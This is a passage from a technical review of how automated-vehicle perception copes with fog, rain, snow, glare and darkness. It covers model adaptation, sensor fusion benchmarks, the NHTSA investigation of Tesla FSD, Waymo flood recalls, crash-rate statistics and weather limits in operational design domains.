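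|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, trained on COCO | 34.2 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| YOLOv8, trained further on SAM3's labels | 50.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |
| SAM3 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

YOLOv8 gains 16 points, which closes almost three quarters of its gap to SAM3, and runs as fast as before. But the gain would probably be smaller on new roads. The frames are half a second apart, and Gohari and colleagues don't mention a time gap between training and test frames, so YOLOv8 may have trained on nearly the same views it was tested on.

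The further training also adapted YOLOv8 to the cameras and routes. Without a version trained only on clear frames from the same drives, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from adapting to weather. The researchers discarded all boxes with a confidence below 0.5 before scoring. If the original YOLOv8 found objects but gave them scores below that threshold, some of the gain may reflect higher confidence scores rather than better detection.

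SAM3's errors also limit the method. On unlit motorways it scores only 26.8, so its labels leave out or misplace many of the objects that a car most needs to detect early.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation continues training the model in the car, using the images the car is recording. In principle, this could help in a snowstorm unlike any in the training data. One common approach adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, but this can also lead it to label everything as road with high confidence.

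A car may drive from fog into a tunnel and out into rain within minutes, so a model that has just adapted to fog may perform poorly in the tunnel or the rain. After adapting to fog for hours, the model may also get worse on clear roads, a problem known as forgetting. Wrong pseudo-labels can also build up, and a car usually has no labelled clear images on board to counteract them.

CoTTA (2022) addresses these problems with an averaged teacher. When the teacher's confidence is low, CoTTA also averages its predictions over several altered copies of the image. To limit how far the model can drift, CoTTA resets a small random share of the weights to their original values at each step. At 1 percent per step, about 63 percent of the weights have been reset at least once after 100 steps. EATA (2022) skips images that are unreliable or similar to earlier ones and penalizes changes to the weights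 that matter most for the original task.

Adapting this way takes a lot of computation. A training step takes roughly three times as much as a prediction, because the program must also work out how to change each weight. If the teacher also processes ten altered copies of the image, each step takes about as much computation as 13 predictions. Leta and colleagues' largest model makes 93 predictions per second on an embedded computer at reduced resolution, so the same computer could run about seven such steps per second, with no capacity left for anything else.

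### Which model did the carmaker test?

A carmaker's test results apply only to the exact weights it tested. If 1,000 cars adapt on their own, there may be 1,000 different, untested models on the road by evening. After a collision, investigators would also need the weights the car was using at that moment.

One possible answer is to adapt only a small part of the model. *FisherTune* includes results for Rein, which, like *Rein++*, trains only added parameters. Rein adds about 3 million, or 1 percent as many as DINOv2 has. Across six bad-weather test sets, Rein averages 64.3, compared with 61.3 when all of DINOv2's parameters are trained. Both models were trained before testing, not on the road, but the result shows that training a small part can be enough. A car could store the 3 million values in about 12 megabytes, so changes would be easy to log or undo. However, changing these values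 can still change any prediction, so the original test results would no longer apply.

The carmaker could instead test the adaptation procedure by running it on many recorded drives and examining the worst results, which is better than testing only the starting model. But the outcome depends on the order in which a car drives through fog, darkness and rain, and no set of recordings covers every order.

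Switching between fixed models avoids the problem, since the carmaker can test each one in advance. But when Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate HRNet for each condition in ACDC and always used the right one, they scored 70.9, compared with 75.0 for a single HRNet trained on all conditions. Each condition-specific model had only a quarter of the training images, so more data might close the gap. A car can also pick the wrong model. DeepLabv3+ trained on snow scores 38.0 at night, 21 points less than the version trained on night images.

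For most carmakers, the better option is to collect images from their cars, adapt the model offline, test it and release it as an update. This takes weeks or months instead of minutes, but snow and darkness recur, so the update will still be useful.

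## Combining cameras, LiDAR and radar

Most automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor. Combining their data should let a car keep detecting objects when fog, darkness or a fault disables one sensor, provided that cameras, LiDAR and radar fail in different conditions and the model can rely on whichever sensor still works well. The experimental evidence that the sensors fail in different conditions is stronger for night than for fog. The evidence that models can rely on the right sensor is mainly limited to those specially trained or designed to do so.

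### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion combines sensor data before detection starts. PointPainting, for example, projects each LiDAR point into the camera image and attaches to the point the class scores that a segmentation model gave that part of the image. A LiDAR detector then processes the points and their scores.

Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges their bounding boxes. It still works if one sensor fails, because the other detectors keep running, but it can discard weak evidence before the merge. For example, if two detectors each give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.2 and drop all boxes below 0.3, the merged output will miss the pedestrian.

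Intermediate fusion combines the features that networks extract from each sensor. Many recent detectors do this on a bird's-eye-view grid. BEVFusion, the baseline in several of the experiments below, works roughly like this:

1. One network extracts features from the camera images and another from the LiDAR points.
2. The LiDAR features go straight into a grid of the ground around the car, because each point has a known position. For the camera features, the model estimates the depth of each part of the image and places the features in the matching cells.
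3. The model joins the camera and LiDAR features of each cell into one list of numbers.
4. A convolutional network processes the grid and corrects small position errors, and a detection head draws the boxes.

### Do the sensors fail in different conditions?

Darkness mainly affects cameras, but fog and snow degrade both cameras and LiDAR, which makes the two sensors much more likely to miss the same car. Suppose each misses 2 percent of cars in clear weather and 50 percent in fog, and it is foggy a tenth of the time. Each sensor then misses 6.8 percent of cars overall. Because both get worse in the same fog, they miss the same car about 2.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent if their misses were unrelated. The rate is higher still if both tend to miss the same distant cars.

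In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) tested fusion in real bad weather. They trained detectors only on clear-weather data from a camera, a LiDAR, a radar and a gated camera. The table gives AP for cars at the hardest of three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 67.8 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
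| Gated camera only | 58.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| LiDAR only | 54.6 | 51.9 | 24.6 | 46.8 |
| Radar only | 8.2 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| All four, joined at the start | 68.6 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| All four, joined just before the boxes | 69.5 | 76.5 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
| All four, exchanging features throughout | 77.8 | 79.6 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| The same, weighted by entropy | 79.5 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 77.9 |

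The best fusion model beats the camera alone by 12 points in clear weather, 14 in light fog and 11 in snow or rain, but by less than 2 in dense fog, the condition its designers most wanted it for. At the easiest difficulty level, the camera alone is slightly ahead in dense fog (87.9 against 87.7). The camera scores higher in dense fog than in clear weather, almost certainly because the scenes are easier. Bijelic and colleagues point out that fewer cars on the road means fewer hidden ones.

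Entropy measures how varied the values in a small patch of sensor data are. For each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the program calculates

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. A patch of even grey has an entropy of zero, and a patch with many different values has a high one. The network converts the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them, so it can turn down a camera that sees only grey. During training, the researchers also removed sensors at random and set their entropy to zero.

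The weighting adds 1.6 points in clear weather and 7.3 in snow or rain, which is good evidence that it helps the network choose between sensors. Entropy is still a rough measure of reliability, because a white wall has low entropy even in perfect weather and random noise has high entropy.

The MUSES dataset allows a similar comparison for segmentation, including at night. Brödermann and colleagues trained one model on camera images alone and another on data from a camera, an event camera, a radar and a LiDAR. They scored both by panoptic quality, which measures how well a model finds each object or surface and traces its outline.

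| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 |
| Gain | 6.5 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.3 |

The extra sensors help most at night and least in fog, as expected from the physics. In fog, 22.3 percent of the labelled objects had no LiDAR points on them and 43.4 percent had fewer than ten, though some of these objects may have been far away. The gain in snow is uncertain because a later paper on the same dataset reports a score of 45.1 for what appears to be the same camera model, which would halve the gain.

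Fusion models cope much better with simulated snow when it leaves one sensor nearly unaffected. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists results on nuScenes-C, where snow hardly affects the LiDAR. The camera-only BEVFormer drops to an mAP of 5.7, while the fusion model BEVFusion still reaches 62.8. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the simulated snow degraded both sensors, and MapTR, a fusion model that maps lane dividers, crossings and road edges, kept only 20 percent of its score on clean data. It kept 79 percent when the cameras failed and the LiDAR kept working.

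The radar-only detector tested by Bijelic and colleagues scored at most 13, although radar is the obvious sensor to add for fog. Their radar scanned a flat plane, so it didn't measure height, and it passed on at most 100 targets. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. *K-Radar* (2022) tested detectors that use only this kind of radar on a dataset with 93,300 labelled objects up to 120 metres away. It reports that the height information was important and that detection stayed robust in bad weather. A 4D radar is therefore a much better candidate for an independent sensor in fog than a second sensor that uses light.

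### When fusion does worse than one sensor

A working sensor helps only if the model uses it. In the dense fog recorded by Bijelic and colleagues, both simple methods of combining the four sensors scored lower than the camera alone (67.1 and 63.2 against 75.0). The models had learned in clear weather that LiDAR and camera data agree, which was no longer true in fog.

Losing the LiDAR can be worse. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) switched off one sensor at a time on nuScenes. The table gives mAP for BEVFusion, UniBEV (a detector designed to handle missing sensors) and their modified BEVFusion.

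| Working sensors | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and cameras | 66.9 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 35.0 | 20.0 |

With six working cameras and no LiDAR, BEVFusion detects almost nothing. BEVFormer, which never had a LiDAR, scores 41.7 on the same dataset.

A damaged LiDAR has a similar effect. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues reduced the LiDAR's 32 beams to four or eight (the paper gives both numbers). BEVFusion dropped from 69.2 to 12.1, and five other fusion detectors scored between 5.2 and 32.6. All six would have scored higher without the LiDAR if they could match BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports the same effect in other models. With a single beam left, two fusion detectors scored 15.2 and 2.2, while a camera-only detector scored 29.8.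 With four beams, one of the two fusion detectors scored 42.1, still above the camera-only detector.

This is probably because LiDAR gives accurate positions in every clean training scene, so training does little to teach the model to detect objects without it.

*MultiCorrupt* compared five fusion detectors under ten corruptions of nuScenes, each at three severity levels. It simulated fog with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, applying the same settings to both the image and the point cloud. The table shows the percentage of its NDS on clean data that each detector keeps, averaged over the three levels.

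| Detector | Fewer beams | Missing cameras | Fog | Snow | Shifted position | Shifted time | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 79 | 97 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 79 | 87 |
| SparseFusion | 69 | 95 | 77 | 77 | 71 | 78 | 83 |
| BEVFusion | 68 | 97 | 75 | 77 | 71 | 74 | 83 |
| TransFusion | 63 | 99 | 75 | 75 | 69 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepInteraction | 66 | 84 | 58 | 76 | 73 | 77 | 80 |

TransFusion selects candidate objects from LiDAR data alone, which probably explains why it loses little accuracy when cameras are missing and the most when LiDAR beams are missing. DeepInteraction exchanges information between camera and LiDAR features from an early stage, so bad data from either sensor can spread, and it performs worst in fog. CMT keeps the two sets of features separate for longer and was trained with sensors removed at random.

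*MultiCorrupt* attributes the ranking to these design choices. That is plausible but unproven, because the five detectors differ in many ways. The averages also hide large drops in performance. BEVFusion keeps an average of 68 percent of its NDS across the three levels of beam loss, but in tests by Essl and colleagues its NDS fell from 70.3 to 30.5 with four beams.

### Sensors that disagree about place and time

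Two working sensors can also cause a model to make errors if their data no longer line up. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) lists ordinary causes, namely vibration or a loose mounting, which shifts a sensor's position, and an unstable computer, an overloaded cable or a bad connection, which delays its data.

If a camera turns by 1 degree relative to the LiDAR, its features for an object 50 metres away land 87 centimetres to the side. At 3 degrees the offset is 2.6 metres, so the features may land on another road user. A delay of a tenth of a second between the two sensors shifts an oncoming car by 2.8 metres if both cars are driving at 50 km/h.

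*MultiCorrupt* rotates the sensors by 1 degree in 20 percent of the data at the first level, 2 degrees in 40 percent at the second, and 3 degrees in 60 percent at the third. To simulate a time shift, it repeats an old frame in the same percentages of the data. Essl and colleagues report BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score (NDS) at each level.

| Misalignment | None | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
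|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 70.3 | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| Time | 70.3 | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |

Since the angle and the share of affected data rise together, these scores can't show how much worse 3 degrees is than 1. A carmaker setting a tolerance for its sensor mountings would need a test that changes only the angle. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues ran a test closer to that, in which a rotation of 2 degrees and a shift of 20 centimetres lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 69.2 to 46.8.

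### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is to remove a sensor at random during training, so the model learns to work without it. Essl and colleagues trained the later part of BEVFusion on a mixture of inputs: both sensors together, LiDAR alone, and cameras alone. When both sensors are present, their version averages the two sets of features. When one is absent, it passes on the other set unchanged.

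The method raised the LiDAR-only score from 56.4 to 64.5 and the camera-only score from 1.1 to 20.0. With both sensors working, mAP rose slightly and NDS fell slightly. The method helped much less with corrupted data, where the share of NDS retained across five corruptions rose from 74.9 to 76.8 percent. One reason may be that the program bypasses an absent sensor, whereas a corrupted one still contributes half of the average.

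Hao and colleagues also found mixed effects when they trained MapTR with missing sensors. The average share of its score that the model kept under 13 corruptions rose only from 69.5 to 70.0 percent. It kept more when cameras failed (82 percent, up from 79) but less when they were misaligned (57 percent, down from 69), a drop that tests with only missing sensors would not have revealed. Combining this training with altered training data and a new fusion module raised the average to 79 percent.

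### Separating, stabilizing and repairing features

Ding and colleagues start from the observation that camera and LiDAR both carry some information about the same things, such as an object's position and size. Their model passes both sensors' features through a shared encoder, and training penalizes differences between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{camera}} - F_{\text{LiDAR}} \rVert^2}{n}$$

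where $n$ is the number of values compared. Separate encoders keep what is specific to each sensor, such as depth from the LiDAR. The shared encoder could make the penalty zero by outputting only zeros, so the researchers add a detection head that has to find objects from the shared features alone. The model then combines the features in three branches, for a corrupted camera, a corrupted LiDAR and both, and weights the branches by how reliable they seem.

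Ding and colleagues trained their model only on clean data and report that it was the most accurate of the models they compared on every type of corruption. This is a stronger kind of test than those used for most remedies. The method still needs at least one sensor to receive a signal from the object.

Other groups leave a finished detector unchanged and add a small correction module, so a carmaker can keep the parts it has already tested. The module by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues works on the fused grid. It first corrects overall shifts in the features, then estimates which cells are unreliable and tries to restore what is missing there. With few LiDAR beams, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 12.1 to 17.5, still less than half of BEVFormer's score. In low light, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 58.8 to 63.2.

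The module's training included both of these corruptions. Its result in simulated fog is more interesting because fog was not among the eight training corruptions. BEVFusion's mAP rose from 54.1 to 67.9 in that test. However, two of the eight resemble fog, since one adds haze to the image and the other removes distant LiDAR points.

In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) correct each sensor's features before fusing them. The table gives the Focals Conv-F detector's AP for cars on KITTI-C.

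| Repair | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | All 20 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 73.7 |
| LiDAR features | 86.2 | 38.8 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 74.5 |
| Camera and LiDAR features | 86.0 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 77.0 |

Repairing only the camera features gives 54.7 in snow, so much of the original loss there probably came from the detector relying on bad image features. The repair modules were trained on artificially corrupted data, and none of these KITTI-C results involves real weather.

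The same caution applies to the highest score on this benchmark. Using features from the Segment Anything Model, Song and colleagues report an AP of 86.7 in simulated fog and snow, compared with 62.6 for an earlier fusion detector, but they had pretrained on the benchmark's own corruption types.

### Learning which sensor to trust in real weather

A 2026 competition on the MUSES dataset tested sensor fusion in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. *Adverse-to-the-eXtreme Panoptic Segmentation* (Wang, Peyratout and colleagues, 2026) describes the four finalists. Two teams tried simple ways of combining other sensors with the camera, found no improvement and submitted camera-only models. A third added LiDAR features with a mask marking where LiDAR data exist and scored 47.4, barely above the camera-only baseline of 46.9.

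The winners adapted CAFuser, a model that estimates the weather and light from the camera image and uses that estimate to guide how it combines data from all four sensors. Their version scored 54.6, compared with 59.7 for the original. The original scores 2 points lower at night than during the day, while the camera-only baseline scores 10 points lower.

This is the best evidence here that a model can learn which sensor to rely on. However, CAFuser was trained on bad-weather images, unlike the models whose performance collapsed. Wang and colleagues also warn that the entries differed in pretraining and design as well as in sensors. Because CAFuser estimates the conditions from the camera, mud on that camera could make it rely too much or too little on all the other sensors.

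### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known company to reject this approach. It began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and bases its driver-assistance system on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that LiDAR is an unnecessary expense, that people drive with their eyes and brains, and that extra sensors reduce safety because the car can't determine which is correct when their readings conflict.

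Other companies and researchers argue for combining sensors because cameras fail in some conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar. Bijelic and colleagues, some of whom worked at Mercedes-Benz, call systems with redundant sensors the most promising. Brödermann and colleagues argue that a car can benefit from other sensors because camera signals deteriorate severely at night and in bad weather.

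The experiments partly support Musk's point about disagreement. Simple fusion did worse than a camera in dense fog, and several detectors failed when the LiDAR broke, even though their camera images were good. But the entropy-weighted model and CAFuser did better than cameras alone, so the problem lies at least partly in how the models combine the data. Disagreement can also give the car a useful reason to slow down. If a camera-only car misses a pedestrian in the dark, it has no other kind of sensor to reveal the mistake.

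Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but matching their vision is a low standard in the dark. When annotators labelled Dark Zurich, they could not recognize a quarter of the labelled pixels from the night image alone. A model that matched them would still miss things that a LiDAR might detect. Drivers may miss less than the annotators did, because live eyesight is better than a photograph in some ways.

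Cost is a stronger argument against extra sensors in a private car than in a taxi, which can spread their price over many more hours of driving. LiDAR has become much cheaper since Musk first made this argument, but each additional sensor still needs computing power, cleaning and accurate alignment. According to the MUSES results, leaving out the extra sensors reduces performance more at night than in fog, and any car used all year has to drive at night.

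## What happens on public roads

Tesla's camera-only cars and Waymo's taxis, which also carry LiDAR and radar, drive in ordinary traffic in the United States. Their records show whether a perception error led to a collision, which benchmarks can't measure. A Tesla driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails, but a Waymo taxi has no driver, so the company has to decide in advance what weather is too bad to drive in.

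### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. On 17 October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, after four reports of Teslas crashing with FSD switched on. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the cars had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury.

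On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The table compares the 2024 opening document with its successor, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
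|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | FSD's engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD's degradation detection system fails, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" |

NHTSA's newer wording also covers a narrower question, whether FSD detects when it can't cope with fog and alerts the driver. Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

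A warning given only when an obstacle becomes visible often comes too late. At 110 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the system has to warn the driver as the fog thickens, before the car is visible, so it must judge the quality of its own images. The network by Becker's group was less reliable at this in real bad weather.

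Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean that it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

There may also be more than nine crashes. NHTSA plans to examine six recent incidents that could be related. It reports that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD switched on, which it believes could have led to under-reporting.

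### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers much of what researchers would want to know about any perception system:

- The greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
- The time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognizes it, warns the driver and switches off.
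- The numbers of correct, false and missed detections for two versions of the degradation software.
- All material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any trade-offs Tesla observed. A carmaker that raises its alert threshold in response to complaints about needless braking could make its cars worse at recognizing fog.

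The investigation largely leaves out ordinary rain and darkness because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers may clear rain and headlights may deal with darkness. This limit is reasonable, but wipers don't always solve the problem, as the RAV4's collisions in AAA's spray tests showed.

Tesla describes FSD much more confidently in public than in its analysis of the nine crashes. Elon Musk replied to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In its letter, NHTSA quotes this post and Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

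Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means the network receives the camera's raw readings, it could preserve some faint differences, but it couldn't undo the noise and saturation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results, which would be much better evidence than the claim.

Low sun can also weaken driver monitoring, because drivers wear sunglasses in the same conditions that may impair the front cameras. According to Tesla's owner's manual, as cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the cabin camera's monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

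The investigation appears to have still been open in December 2026. The Digital Trends article, published after a mid-October crash, includes a timeline that lists neither a recall over reduced visibility nor a closure of the case.

### When the car sees the water and drives on

The best-documented weather failure of a Waymo taxi happened on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Transport Topics places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and continued. Waymo describes the defect in the filing: on faster roads, its taxis may slow but not stop in this situation, and could lose control.

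Cameras and LiDAR may detect floodwater without measuring its depth. Muddy water can look much the same at 5 centimetres deep as at 50. A car could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water's surface with a stored map of the dry road, or by checking how much of a kerb or another car's wheels is still visible. It can't stop for every puddle, so it then has to decide whether to drive through, and a higher mAP wouldn't help with that decision.

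Waymo responded the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars operate if the risk of flooding on faster roads is high. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall covering 3,791 driving systems, all those on Waymo's driverless-capable vehicles before the change. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

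The temporary remedy keeps cars away from places where Waymo expects flooding, so it depends on the forecast and the map and doesn't make a car better at judging unexpected water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and that the company then paused service there. In May, Waymo suspended operations in Atlanta and four Texas cities because of flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

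Two later recalls, both unrelated to weather, covered all 4,488 Waymo vehicles because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Stopping the service

On 18 November 2026, almost 59 millimetres of rain fell on central San Francisco, nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and suspended its service shortly after 11 a.m. By then, some cars were already stranded in flooded streets, at least five according to the mayor. Infobae describes a passenger whose car stopped at a flooded junction and stayed there for half an hour, until remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane.

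The published accounts don't make clear which cars stopped because they detected water that was too deep and which stopped because the water had disabled them. Either can block an ambulance, but the remedies differ, because a car that correctly stops before deep water still needs somewhere safe to wait, while one that stops in the middle of a flood detected the danger too late.

Five days later, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecast rain and coastal flooding. It had been talking with the city for several days. The company gave no date for resuming and planned to bring the service back gradually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Other operators have used simpler rules, such as the Mcity shuttle's limit on continuous wiper use.

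Pausing the service before a storm avoids both kinds of failure, but people may need the service then. Pausing works less well for sudden events, such as a cloudburst or a patch of fog, because cars already on the road still have to get somewhere safe.

### Validation for rain, fog and snow

Waymo said in October 2025 that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. To extend this to snow, it combines driving on public roads, tests on closed courses and simulation. On the closed courses, it can make a car lose traction on ice. It simulates rare events, such as the heavy snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. The cars are meant to distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, and to adjust their speed and braking when they detect less grip. They also share weather data with other Waymo cars in the same city.

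This mixture is sensible because each method covers something the others miss. But Waymo's account describes the tests without showing how well the cars did. It gives no crash rates, no pass mark, and no visibility or snowfall rate at which the service stops.

The one figure for snow is "tens of thousands of miles", driven in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. That may be enough to collect varied training data, but it is far too little to measure safety. If crashes happen at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

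$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-rn}$$

A fleet that averages three crashes over a given distance has about a 5 percent chance of driving that distance without one. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, its true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 3 in 50,000, or about one crash every 17,000 miles. US police record very roughly one crash per half a million miles of ordinary driving. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would not show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, so most of the evidence for snow has to come from track tests and simulation.

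Waymo launched its service in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars there in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its newer Ojai taxis are built to perform better in bad weather. Denver could provide the first large set of data on driverless cars in snow if Waymo keeps operating on snowy days.

### Why crash rates by weather are hard to calculate

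Nine crashes show that FSD can fail in glare, fog or dust with fatal results. To learn how often it fails, researchers would need the distance driven in those conditions, with and without FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

Exposure to low sun would be fairly easy to calculate from a car's recorded positions and times, because the sun's position is known and the car's heading follows from its route. Clouds and buildings would add some error. Exposure to fog is harder to calculate, since fog can cover one valley and leave the next clear, and there may be no weather station in either. The cars' own records could fill this gap, but they would omit any fog that the system failed to recognize.

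Crash reports alone are poor evidence of how weather or darkness affects automated driving, because they don't show how much the vehicles drove in those conditions. If 5 percent of an automated taxi fleet's crashes happen in rain, compared with 10 percent for human drivers in the same city, the taxis may be better in rain or may drive less in it. The Los Angeles Times analysed NHTSA's data on Waymo and found that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries. That is reassuring about severity, but it is not a crash rate and doesn't distinguish wet roads from dry or day from night.

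The causes are also hard for outsiders to check. NHTSA's summaries list the Tesla crashes mainly by report number, and Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential and publish only redacted versions. Without the camera images and the software's output, outsiders can't tell whether a car failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and responded badly.

Pausing in storms also makes a driverless service look safer than it would if it drove in all weather. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, and do 5 percent of their driving in storms. Their average is 4.4. A taxi service that is exactly as safe as they are in ordinary weather, but stops in storms, has a rate of 4.0 and appears 9 percent safer. Avoiding storms protects the company's passengers, but some people who can't get a taxi will drive themselves, and any crashes they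 have will be included in the human figures. A fair comparison would exclude human driving during the same storms.

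## Weather in the safety case for automated vehicles

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an automated vehicle, the safety case begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to drive itself. The manufacturer has to state these conditions, show that the vehicle can drive safely in them and make sure it stops driving itself when they no longer hold.

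### Stating weather limits in numbers

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a hierarchy of headings for describing an ODD. PAS 1883, which the British standards body BSI published in 2020, has a similar one. Both cover scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). The manufacturer fills in the limits for its own vehicle.

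Those limits should be numbers, because "heavy rain" means different things to different people. US meteorologists use the term above 7.6 millimetres per hour, while the survey by Zhang and colleagues uses it only above 25. The ODD of a hypothetical taxi with a top speed of 80 km/h might contain these entries:

| Condition | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of at least 200 m (distance at which 5% of contrast remains) | Loss of contrast with distance, LiDAR backscatter |
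| Rain | At most 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Rain sensor, weather radar data |
| Illumination | Daylight, or at least 5 lux from street lamps | Light sensor, map of lit roads |
| Low sun | Sun at least 10° above the horizon, or more than 30° from the direction of travel | Time, position and heading |

At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 60 metres to stop. An object 60 metres away keeps about 40 percent of its contrast when visibility is 200 metres, according to the fog equation. Whether that is enough depends on the detector, so the manufacturer needs detection results plotted against visibility. The entries permit any combination of values within the limits, such as rain of 10 mm/h on a lamp-lit street at night, and the manufacturer has to test these combinations too.

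The AVSC, an industry consortium, argues that no third party can determine a vehicle's complete operational design domain (ODD) by testing it, so manufacturers must describe it in enough detail for regulators and road operators as well as customers.

### Low sun and the four areas of ISO 21448

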